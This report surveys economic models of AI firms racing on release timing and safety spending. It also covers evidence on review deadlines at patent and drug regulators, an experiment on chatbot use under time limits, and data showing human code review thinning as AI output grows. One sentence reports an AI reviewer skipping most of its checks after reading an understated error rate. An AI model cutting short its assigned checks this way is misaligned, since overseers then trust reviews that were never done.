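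Askell and colleagues also consider why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from releasing products early. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions. Repeated dealings also help, because a firm that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation later. But firms must be clear about what counts as a breach, which is harder to define for "adequate testing" than for a price.

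### Recent models of release timing and safety spending

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can launch now or test first and launch later. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival launches later. Suppose a product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A firm serving the whole market would earn $100 million per period from a safe product and lose $450 million on an unsafe one, so launching without testing would lose it $10 million on average in the first period. Suppose also that testing would detect every unsafe product, the two products' risks are independent, and later profits count as much as current ones.

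Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, both firms launch early if an early launcher would keep more than about 66 per cent of the later market, and both wait if it would keep less than about 58 per cent. Between those shares, a firm launches early only if it expects its rival to, since two early launchers split the initial loss. The researchers call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Early launches become more likely if the two products tend to share the same faults, because then both are safe at the same time more often, and the firms more often compete for the same customers.

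Competition can also delay launches. If tests are unreliable and the firms' products probably have the same faults, each firm may prefer to let the other launch first and learn from its failure. More liability isn't always better. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, a firm without rivals makes the best choice for society when it pays for half of the harm, because it receives half of the benefit. Even with liability at the right level, competition can cause firms to launch too early.

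In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed of development at every moment rather than just once. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at top speed with pacing, in which firms that are level at the safety limit advance no faster than safety research.

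If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms do better by racing, so pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, unconditional racing cannot last, because a firm would gain by slowing down temporarily even if its rival kept racing. Between the two limits, both firms would prefer pacing but can get stuck in a race, much as in the second table above. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier.

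Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that breaks the truce can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At some middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information instead increases risk, because teams decide only once and can use it only to judge when a risk is worth taking. In a continuing race, firms can also use information to detect and punish cheating.

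*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide their resources between safety and speed. It finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". When there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer, because firms put some of those resources into safety.

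Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that one firm's credible promise to slow down leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic. In Gan's main scenario, three labs each put 50 per cent of their computing power into making models more capable and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would cut the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab slowed to the speed set by that rule, the other two would put in 35 per cent of their computing power instead of 50, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the prize for winning were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps, rivals could respond to slight restraint by one lab by speeding up.

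Higher safety spending doesn't necessarily slow the race either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs increase their research share to 75 per cent by taking computing power from customers. The risk still falls, but only to 54 per cent. The starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages.

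### Objections to the race models

Safety is often part of what customers buy, although most of these models treat it as something that slows a firm down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on one provider's language model and pay for the accidents it causes. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Gan's model, by contrast, the desire to take a rival's customers makes firms hurry.

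Tsoy's result depends on who pays for accidents. The provider of the underlying model may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the value this creates for downstream firms. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelled bookings, but most cannot judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incentives are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. These victims may never have been customers. Competition on quality should therefore encourage careful testing for reliability but do little to encourage testing for dangers to outsiders.

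Another objection is that a leader with a wide margin can wait. This follows from the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader takes complete precautions once its lead is at least *e*. Giving defenders early access is a further reason for a leader to delay general release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lab can protect users from cyberattacks by giving a new model to defenders first, and that the best head start balances this benefit against the drawbacks of delay. A close rival increases those drawbacks, so it should shorten the head start.

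A firm with a lead may not slow down, even if it has time to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race regardless, and it earns slightly less by letting the rival catch up than by racing on. Pausing earns it more only if both firms will keep to a safe pace afterwards. A lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a two-player game chose the unsafe option more often. The game was far simpler than running a company, but the result suggests that a wide gap won't make every firm more careful.

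Sceptics say that firms and governments use the race as an excuse. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls the "arms race" the standard answer to why developers don't stop. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no end point, that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. If they are right, a firm that waits loses much less than the race models assume.

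The lack of a finish line isn't a serious problem, since firms can also race to stay ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The size of the first-mover advantage matters much more. Choi and colleagues argue that early firms gain from user data, from using their own models for research, and from customers' reluctance to switch, but they acknowledge that the data advantage may be weak where learning soon levels off. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. If firms wrongly believe the advantage is large, they will still hurry, and better information about its size might slow the race without any new rule.

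### Telling a race from underpriced harm

In the two-firm game, firms launch early because being first brings extra sales and because they pay for only a third of the damage. Both firms test if either condition is removed, so it makes little sense to assign each one a percentage of the problem. In Gan's model, too, the share attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for market leadership before anything else closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the harm from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. These figures assume a starting risk of 75 per cent; at 25 per cent, they fall to 69 and 20 per cent. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that labs race at an assumed speed, so the figures don't measure how strong it is in reality.

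A firm might not test properly even if it had no rivals. If it had to pay only 5 per cent of the damage, launching early would cost it $1.5 million and save it $4 million in testing. It would launch early even with the whole market to itself, so competition would not be the cause and removing its rivals would not help.

The most direct evidence of why a firm cuts tests would come from its products without close competitors. A firm that cuts tests only because of a race should test those products fully, while a firm that ignores harm to others should cut tests on them too. A firm's reaction when a rival delays is less informative. In the first table, launching early is the best reply to either choice by the rival, so even a racing firm would still launch early.

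A second clue is how firms respond to a rule that binds all of them equally. Racing firms should welcome it, because it raises their profits from 40 to 46. Firms that paid only 5 per cent of the damage should oppose it, because they would earn 48.5 each by launching early together. Similarly, in the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies earn 2.0 each per round if both act unsafely and 1.0 if both act safely, but the harm from acting unsafely comes later as accumulated risk. Companies that ignored this risk would have no reason to want a common rule. But support for regulation is imperfect evidence of a race, since established firms may also hope that it will keep out new competitors.

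Changes in liability offer another way to check whether competition reduces safety testing. Raising the share of the damage a firm must pay for from 5 to 20 per cent would be enough to make it test if it had no rival, but competing firms would keep launching early until the share reached 80 per cent. If a modest increase leads to longer tests only where competition is weak, competition is probably holding back testing elsewhere.

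Some checks, such as recording faults and monitoring a model after release, don't delay a launch. If they also need few staff and little computing power, a race gives a firm hardly any reason to skip them. A firm that skips them anyway is probably ignoring harm to others or, as Askell and colleagues point out, may not know how risky its system is.

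## Experiments and natural experiments on time limits

The economic models above assume that reviewers with less time find fewer errors. Ordinary records are a poor test of this, because reviewers spend longer on difficult cases. Longer reviews may therefore contain more mistakes, even if the extra time prevented some. Researchers can instead set time limits at random or look for a natural experiment, in which an administrative rule changes the review time for reasons unrelated to the case.

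### Patent examiners and their hours

The US Patent Office allots its examiners a number of hours per application and reduces the allotment as they rise through the pay grades. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications that the office decided by July 2012.

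Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. In that time they read it, search for earlier patents and publications that describe the same idea, and argue with the applicant. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. One would therefore expect examiners who run out of time to grant more patents.

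Supervisors assign applications within a technical team roughly at random, so promotion shouldn't change the quality of the applications an examiner receives. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences between strict and lenient examiners don't distort the result. The table gives the hours allotted for applications on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate since grade 7 across all fields.

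| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise after adjusting for years of service (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Over the whole period the office granted 68 per cent of applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that roughly halving the hours raises the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the specification. They estimate that if every examiner had the hours of a grade 7 examiner, the grant rate would be 14 points lower, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. That would be expensive, since a grade 14 examiner would spend almost twice as long on each application. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal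 to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they estimate that doubling all examination times would lower the grant rate by 19 points, but this would give junior examiners more hours than anyone in the table has.

Examiners' grant rates jump at each promotion and later drift down. That timing doesn't fit the idea that examiners become more lenient with age. By the ninth year at grade 14, the rate is about 7 percentage points lower than on arrival, perhaps because examiners learn to build a case for rejection faster.

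Supervision is a more serious rival explanation. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off on their own decisions, so they lose a supervisor's check as well as some hours. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grants also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Rejections for obviousness also declined most consistently, and these take longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Both facts suggest that time matters. But in the last column, a 39 per cent cut in hours up to grade 13 goes with a rise of 5.0 points, while the remaining 15 per cent cut goes with a rise of 5.8. Lighter supervision may explain part of that final rise, unless each lost hour matters more when fewer are left.

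A higher grant rate could be an improvement, since junior examiners may reject applications that deserve a patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at what happened to the patents afterwards. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. After four years, owners were 22 points less likely to renew patents an examiner granted at grade 14 than those the same examiner granted at grade 7. After eight years, the gap was 42 points. The share of earlier documents listed in the patent that came from the examiner also fell by 4 points, a rough sign that examiners searched less. Later patents cited grade 14 patents about as often as grade 7 patents.

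The extra grants alone cannot explain the fall in renewals. If grants rise from about 54 to 73 per 100 applications, the extra ones make up roughly a quarter of all patents. Even if owners renewed none of them, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points, so something else must have contributed to the 42-point fall. Nearly two-thirds of the four-year decline also coincided with the two promotions that lighten supervision. The extra patents were probably weak, but renewal rates don't reliably measure how weak.

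### Drug approvals before a deadline

The Patent Office limits the hours of work on a case, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines in calendar days, which Congress introduced with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The agency was to decide nine in ten applications within the deadline, which was six months for important new treatments and twelve months for most others (ten months since 1997).

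Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and found that the first group later had more safety problems. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the analysis to approvals up to 2008. They showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For priority drugs still under review, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before 1992, approvals had not bunched around the sixth month.

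Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued more of their dosage forms too, but that difference could be due to chance. When events are common, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. For example, if 10 per cent of the other drugs got a new black-box warning, about 27 per cent of the pre-deadline drugs would get one, rather than 33 per cent.

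However, approval dates aren't random. A drug approved in month five may have been an easy case, and one approved in month twelve may have raised doubts that took reviewers time to resolve. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and the manufacturer's experience. They also compared pre-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same point in the review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. The comparison helps, but much else about drugs and medicine changed between the two periods.

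They suspect the damage occurs at the very end of the process, when reviewers settle the label's wording and the plans for managing risks. Deadlines also skew an agency's incentives, because everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a hasty approval emerges years later, if at all. The FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its deadlines.

The FDA immediately disputed the 2008 article. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it couldn't replicate the numbers, and deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group is small, and because safety withdrawals are rare, moving a few drugs between groups could change the result.

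Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raise the same objection to the later paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report several clear errors in its data and say that it left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected the data and added variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had already taken part in the dispute over the 2008 article, so the critique was not independent, but neither was the paper it criticised. Both sides accept that approvals bunch before deadlines, but whether the bunched approvals are less safe is still open. With so few withdrawals, a non-significant result doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless.

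### Approvals in December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this problem by looking at deadlines that no law imposes. Between 1980 and 2016, the FDA granted 15 per cent of its approvals in December, about twice the average for other months. Approvals in Europe and Asia also surge in December. American approvals also jump in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

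In both the US and the EU, drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease from the same year. There were also more reports after Decembers in which regulators had approved an unusually large share of the year's drugs. The result held after adjustments for the size of the US market, which were needed because a drug gets more reports when more people take it. December drugs were no more novel than others. Manufacturers also did not seem to be timing risky applications for a lenient December review, because drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest.

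This is better evidence than the comparison around formal deadlines, since the month has little to do with the drug. Still, Cohen and colleagues don't observe how many hours reviewers spent on each application, so they infer the haste from the surge.

Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimate the harm. An average of 77 drugs are approved each December. If each draws a fifth more reports than the usual 1,200 or so, that makes about 18,500 additional reports a year. Deaths make up 7.6 per cent of American reports, which implies about 1,400 additional deaths a year. Other assumptions take the figure as high as 9,000. The calculation treats the suspected drug as the cause of every reported death, and it leaves out the patients who benefited. The researchers acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hastier review could do more good than harm. But that would be a reason to relax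 the standard all year rather than only before Christmas. They suggest capping the number of approvals in a month, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved in the rush.

### Fees that pay for reviewers

The 1992 law also made drug companies pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers. Staff at its drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues, although some of that growth may predate the fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because the same law introduced both fees and deadlines, these figures can't separate the effect of the additional staff from that of the pressure to finish.

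They also don't show that reviewers did less work on each drug. If an agency doubles its staff and halves its deadline, it can still spend as many working hours on every application. But the shorter deadline leaves less time for steps that extra staff can't speed up, such as waiting for a company to answer or a committee to meet.

The way an agency collects fees can distort its decisions. The FDA risked losing money if it was late, which rewarded speed. Wasserman testified to the US Senate that the Patent Office's examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The rest comes from fees for issuing and renewing patents, which the office collects only if it grants them, so it gains financially by granting more when revenue runs short. Giving examiners more time would not remove this incentive by itself. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed combining extra time with a new fee structure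 and a limit on repeat applications.

### An experiment with an AI assistant

None of these reviewers were checking a machine's output. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) comes closer, with a randomised experiment on 393 people in the US. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the water supply. They had to read seven documents and write an essay explaining their decision.

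Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Zhi and colleagues awarded points for making valid arguments, citing the documents and assessing how trustworthy those documents were, and deducted points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

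| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Without the chatbot, people with 30 minutes scored about twice as high as people with 10. Having the chatbot from the start seemed to help people with 10 minutes and hold back people with 30. Partial eta squared, the usual measure of effect size, can be calculated from the published test statistics. By this measure, time accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors leave unexplained, and the interaction between time and chatbot access accounts for about 5 per cent.

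The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 50 people in each cell, most of the individual differences between groups could be due to chance. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it late, but not significantly better than the group without it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores between the chatbot groups were significant.

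The records of what people did help explain the pattern. Participants without the chatbot made an average of 2.1 more arguments of their own (ones not found in any chatbot response) when given the longer period, compared with 0.07 more for those who had the chatbot throughout. Those who had it throughout also remembered less of the documents after 30 minutes than people who had worked alone, and were worse at judging which documents to trust (34 per cent correct against 44). Yet people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a manager may not learn much by asking reviewers whether they are still thinking for themselves.

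Late access had one advantage when people had 30 minutes. Those who got the chatbot at the end made as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Several had argued only against the settlement and then used the chatbot to find points in its favour. With 10 minutes, 38 per cent of the late group said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively.

### Too little time or too much trust

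Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, can look the same as a shortage of time, because either can lead a reviewer to approve something wrong. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the time and the advice separately. Suppose people judge cases on which the AI is wrong, and make mistakes at these invented rates.

| | Five minutes per case | One minute per case |
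|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong AI advice | 30% | 55% |

Haste alone adds 15 percentage points to the error rate, and bad advice from the AI adds 20 even when people have plenty of time. Together they add 45, 10 more than the sum of the two, because people in a hurry rely on the AI more. Giving everyone five minutes would cut the error rate from 55 to 30 per cent, but the 20 points that come from trusting the AI would remain. The experiment also needs cases in which the AI is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to perform very well.

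Zhi and colleagues varied both time and access to AI, but they found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so their results can't show how often people in a hurry accept a wrong answer. The results do suggest that more time won't automatically restore independent thinking, since participants with constant access to AI gained much less from the extra 20 minutes than those who worked alone. Zhi and colleagues cite two experiments closer to ordinary review, by Cao and colleagues and by Swaroop and colleagues, which varied time pressure while people chose whether to follow AI recommendations. Agreement alone is hard to interpret, because if the AI is usually right, a person who agrees with it more often under pressure may be making a sensible choice.

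Patent examiners had no machine to defer to, so over-reliance on AI can't explain why they granted more patents when they had fewer hours. By contrast, the AI reviewer in Lijo's test skipped most of its checks after reading an understated error rate. It stopped because further checks seemed pointless at that rate, so a longer time limit would have made no difference. An organisation with this problem needs to tell its reviewers how often the system is wrong, perhaps by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers know the error rate and still miss errors because the next case is waiting, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer cases.

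### What carries over to AI systems

Time limits can increase or reduce approvals, depending on what happens when time runs out. Patent examiners have to grant an application unless they can justify a rejection, so a shortage of time leads to more patents. Automated decisions that take effect unless somebody objects work the same way. When nothing takes effect until a person approves it, a careful reviewer who is short of time may leave good cases waiting or turn them down.

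The percentage found for patent examiners, who have 20 hours, is a poor guide to the effect of time limits on code review. Halving the time can do much more harm when reviewers have little of it to begin with. In Lijo's model of checking, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer with 20 minutes catches 98 per cent of errors, one with 10 minutes catches 86 per cent, and one with five minutes catches 63 per cent.

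Expertise probably reduces the effect of time limits. Examiners became stricter again after several years at the same grade, which suggests that they learned to work within fewer hours. But they were applying fairly stable rules to familiar technology. People who review an AI system's output may have to learn its faults again with each new version.

The participants in Zhi and colleagues' experiment were not experts. They earned the same hourly rate whatever they wrote, and a bad argument had no consequences for anyone. A professional who has to answer for mistakes might read the documents properly even with a chatbot at hand. But high stakes don't guarantee careful work. Regulators know that a dangerous drug can kill people, yet the December approvals suggest that they still rush at the end of the year. The FDA's lopsided incentives may be the finding that applies best to AI companies, because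 a late launch is just as visible to their managers and the harm from a skipped check is just as slow to appear.

The comparison with drugs is limited because deadlines cut short different work in drug review and AI testing. By the time the FDA receives an application, the drug has usually been through five to ten years of trials in people, and reviewers assess the results. With less time, they read the existing evidence less closely, but the regulator can return to it after approval. Outside testers of an AI model often have to produce the evidence themselves during the test window, so a shorter window means that they never run some tests and there are no results to review later.

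## Records and surveys of code review

Software teams keep better records of review than most other organisations. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line. Colleagues comment on it, ask for revisions, and approve or reject it. If they approve it, someone merges it into the main program. If the change later causes trouble, someone can revert it by submitting another pull request that undoes it. Platforms such as GitHub log every step with a name and a time, so researchers can count who reviewed what and how often a team reverted a change.

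Code review logs don't show whether anyone read the code, so an approval after an hour of careful reading looks the same as one after five seconds. Automated accounts also post reviews, and a researcher who mistakes these accounts for people will overstate how much reviewing people do.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and did not limit spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

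Early users of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues instead compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30 per cent, while the colleagues' output rises by 10 per cent. The estimated effect of AI is then a rise of about 18 per cent (1.30 ÷ 1.10). This estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

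The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is that AI had raised each user's output by 46 per cent by April 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The simplest method put the average gain over all months of AI use at about 42 per cent. Two stricter methods put it at about 14 and 18 per cent, and either of those results could be due to chance. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and reviewers had more changes to read, and longer ones.

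The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns apply the shares to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

| Pull requests with | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
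| A written human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share reviewed fell. But the number with a written comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

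These figures describe one company over time and, unlike the estimates of output, have no comparison group. Part of the fall in coverage was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Waiting times suggest that the company got faster by sending fewer changes through detailed review. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026, so detailed reviews remained slower than before. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked at 66 hours and then fell.

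Review coverage seems to have fallen for all kinds of code as volume grew, so trust in AI-written code probably doesn't explain the fall. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The labelled ones also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

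### Did the lost reviews matter?

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests as human review declined. Developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the company had stopped doing reviews that achieved little. Approvals without comments may never have caught much, and the AI reviewer may have found what a hurried colleague would have found.

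But a revert is a narrow measure of harm. It happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Reverts therefore miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. AI also makes repairs easier, so developers may now fix faulty changes they would once have reverted. The company's records fit this possibility, since bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

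Less human review could raise the revert rate by too little to notice. If human reviewers prevent one revert for every 100 pull requests they check, cutting coverage from 89 to 68 per cent would add about 0.2 reverts per 100 pull requests. If the usual rate were 2 per 100, few people would spot the rise in a monthly chart, and a slight improvement in the AI tools would hide it. The tools did improve over the period, and automated review spread, so the stable revert rate is the net result of several changes.

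The rate also matters less to customers than the number of faults they encounter. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, more slowly than output.

*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, cites a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which found that higher AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable delivery. This is a correlation and isn't specifically about review, but it is a reason not to generalise from one company's reverts.

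The stable revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary. To test whether they were, a company could randomly choose which low-risk changes skip human review, then count faults of every kind in the reviewed and unreviewed changes for a year or more.

### Public projects on GitHub

By contrast, human review of AI agents' code became more common on GitHub, where anyone can inspect the records of public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than two and a half million pull requests from 2,860 projects, all of which had received pull requests from AI coding agents, which can write and submit a whole change. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of the agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about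 12 per cent, slightly below the steady rate of about 14 per cent for human-written pull requests.

A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed changes. In every month, the median project reviewed nearly all the agent-written pull requests it merged. The share of projects that merged all such pull requests unreviewed fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. Projects also seemed to consider risk. Those that skipped some reviews left 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes.

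Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on who counts as its author. The table gives the average across projects for the whole period. Its shares without review are higher than the 12 and 14 per cent above because the averages include the early months and weight all projects equally, regardless of size.

| Who examined the merged pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
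|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as the author, only 25.4 per cent of agent-written pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48 per cent of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, that person can be the independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written pull requests rises to 65.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. The stricter one seems better for judging oversight, because someone who reads their agent's code does check it, but also wants the change merged and may have misdescribed the task.

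The choice affects the trend too. In the figures that fell from over half to 12 per cent, a pull request counts as reviewed even if only the agent's user examined it. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review grew much less than review overall.

Several differences could explain why coverage rose on GitHub and fell at the company. The company started with people reviewing nearly everything and then tripled its volume, while many public projects began by merging agents' work unchecked and later applied their normal rules to it. Maintainers of public projects can also ignore submissions, and Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage only among merged pull requests. A project whose volunteers are overwhelmed could therefore have a growing pile of unread submissions and still have high coverage.

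### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

A project can review more of its agents' work while each review becomes less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made between January and July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 per cent became less so.

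They also divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into tenths. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, while the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals.

Reviewers became more lenient towards agents' pull requests relative to human ones. In January 2025, they approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of human ones in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than human work. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the change.

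However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, and that the drop in comments therefore suggests carelessness. This argument is weak because comments mostly reflect the problems a reviewer finds. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line.

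The statistical analysis gives somewhat better support for habituation. A reviewer's number of past reviews predicted approval, while the calendar date predicted almost nothing. If improved agents were the cause, the date should have predicted approval. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

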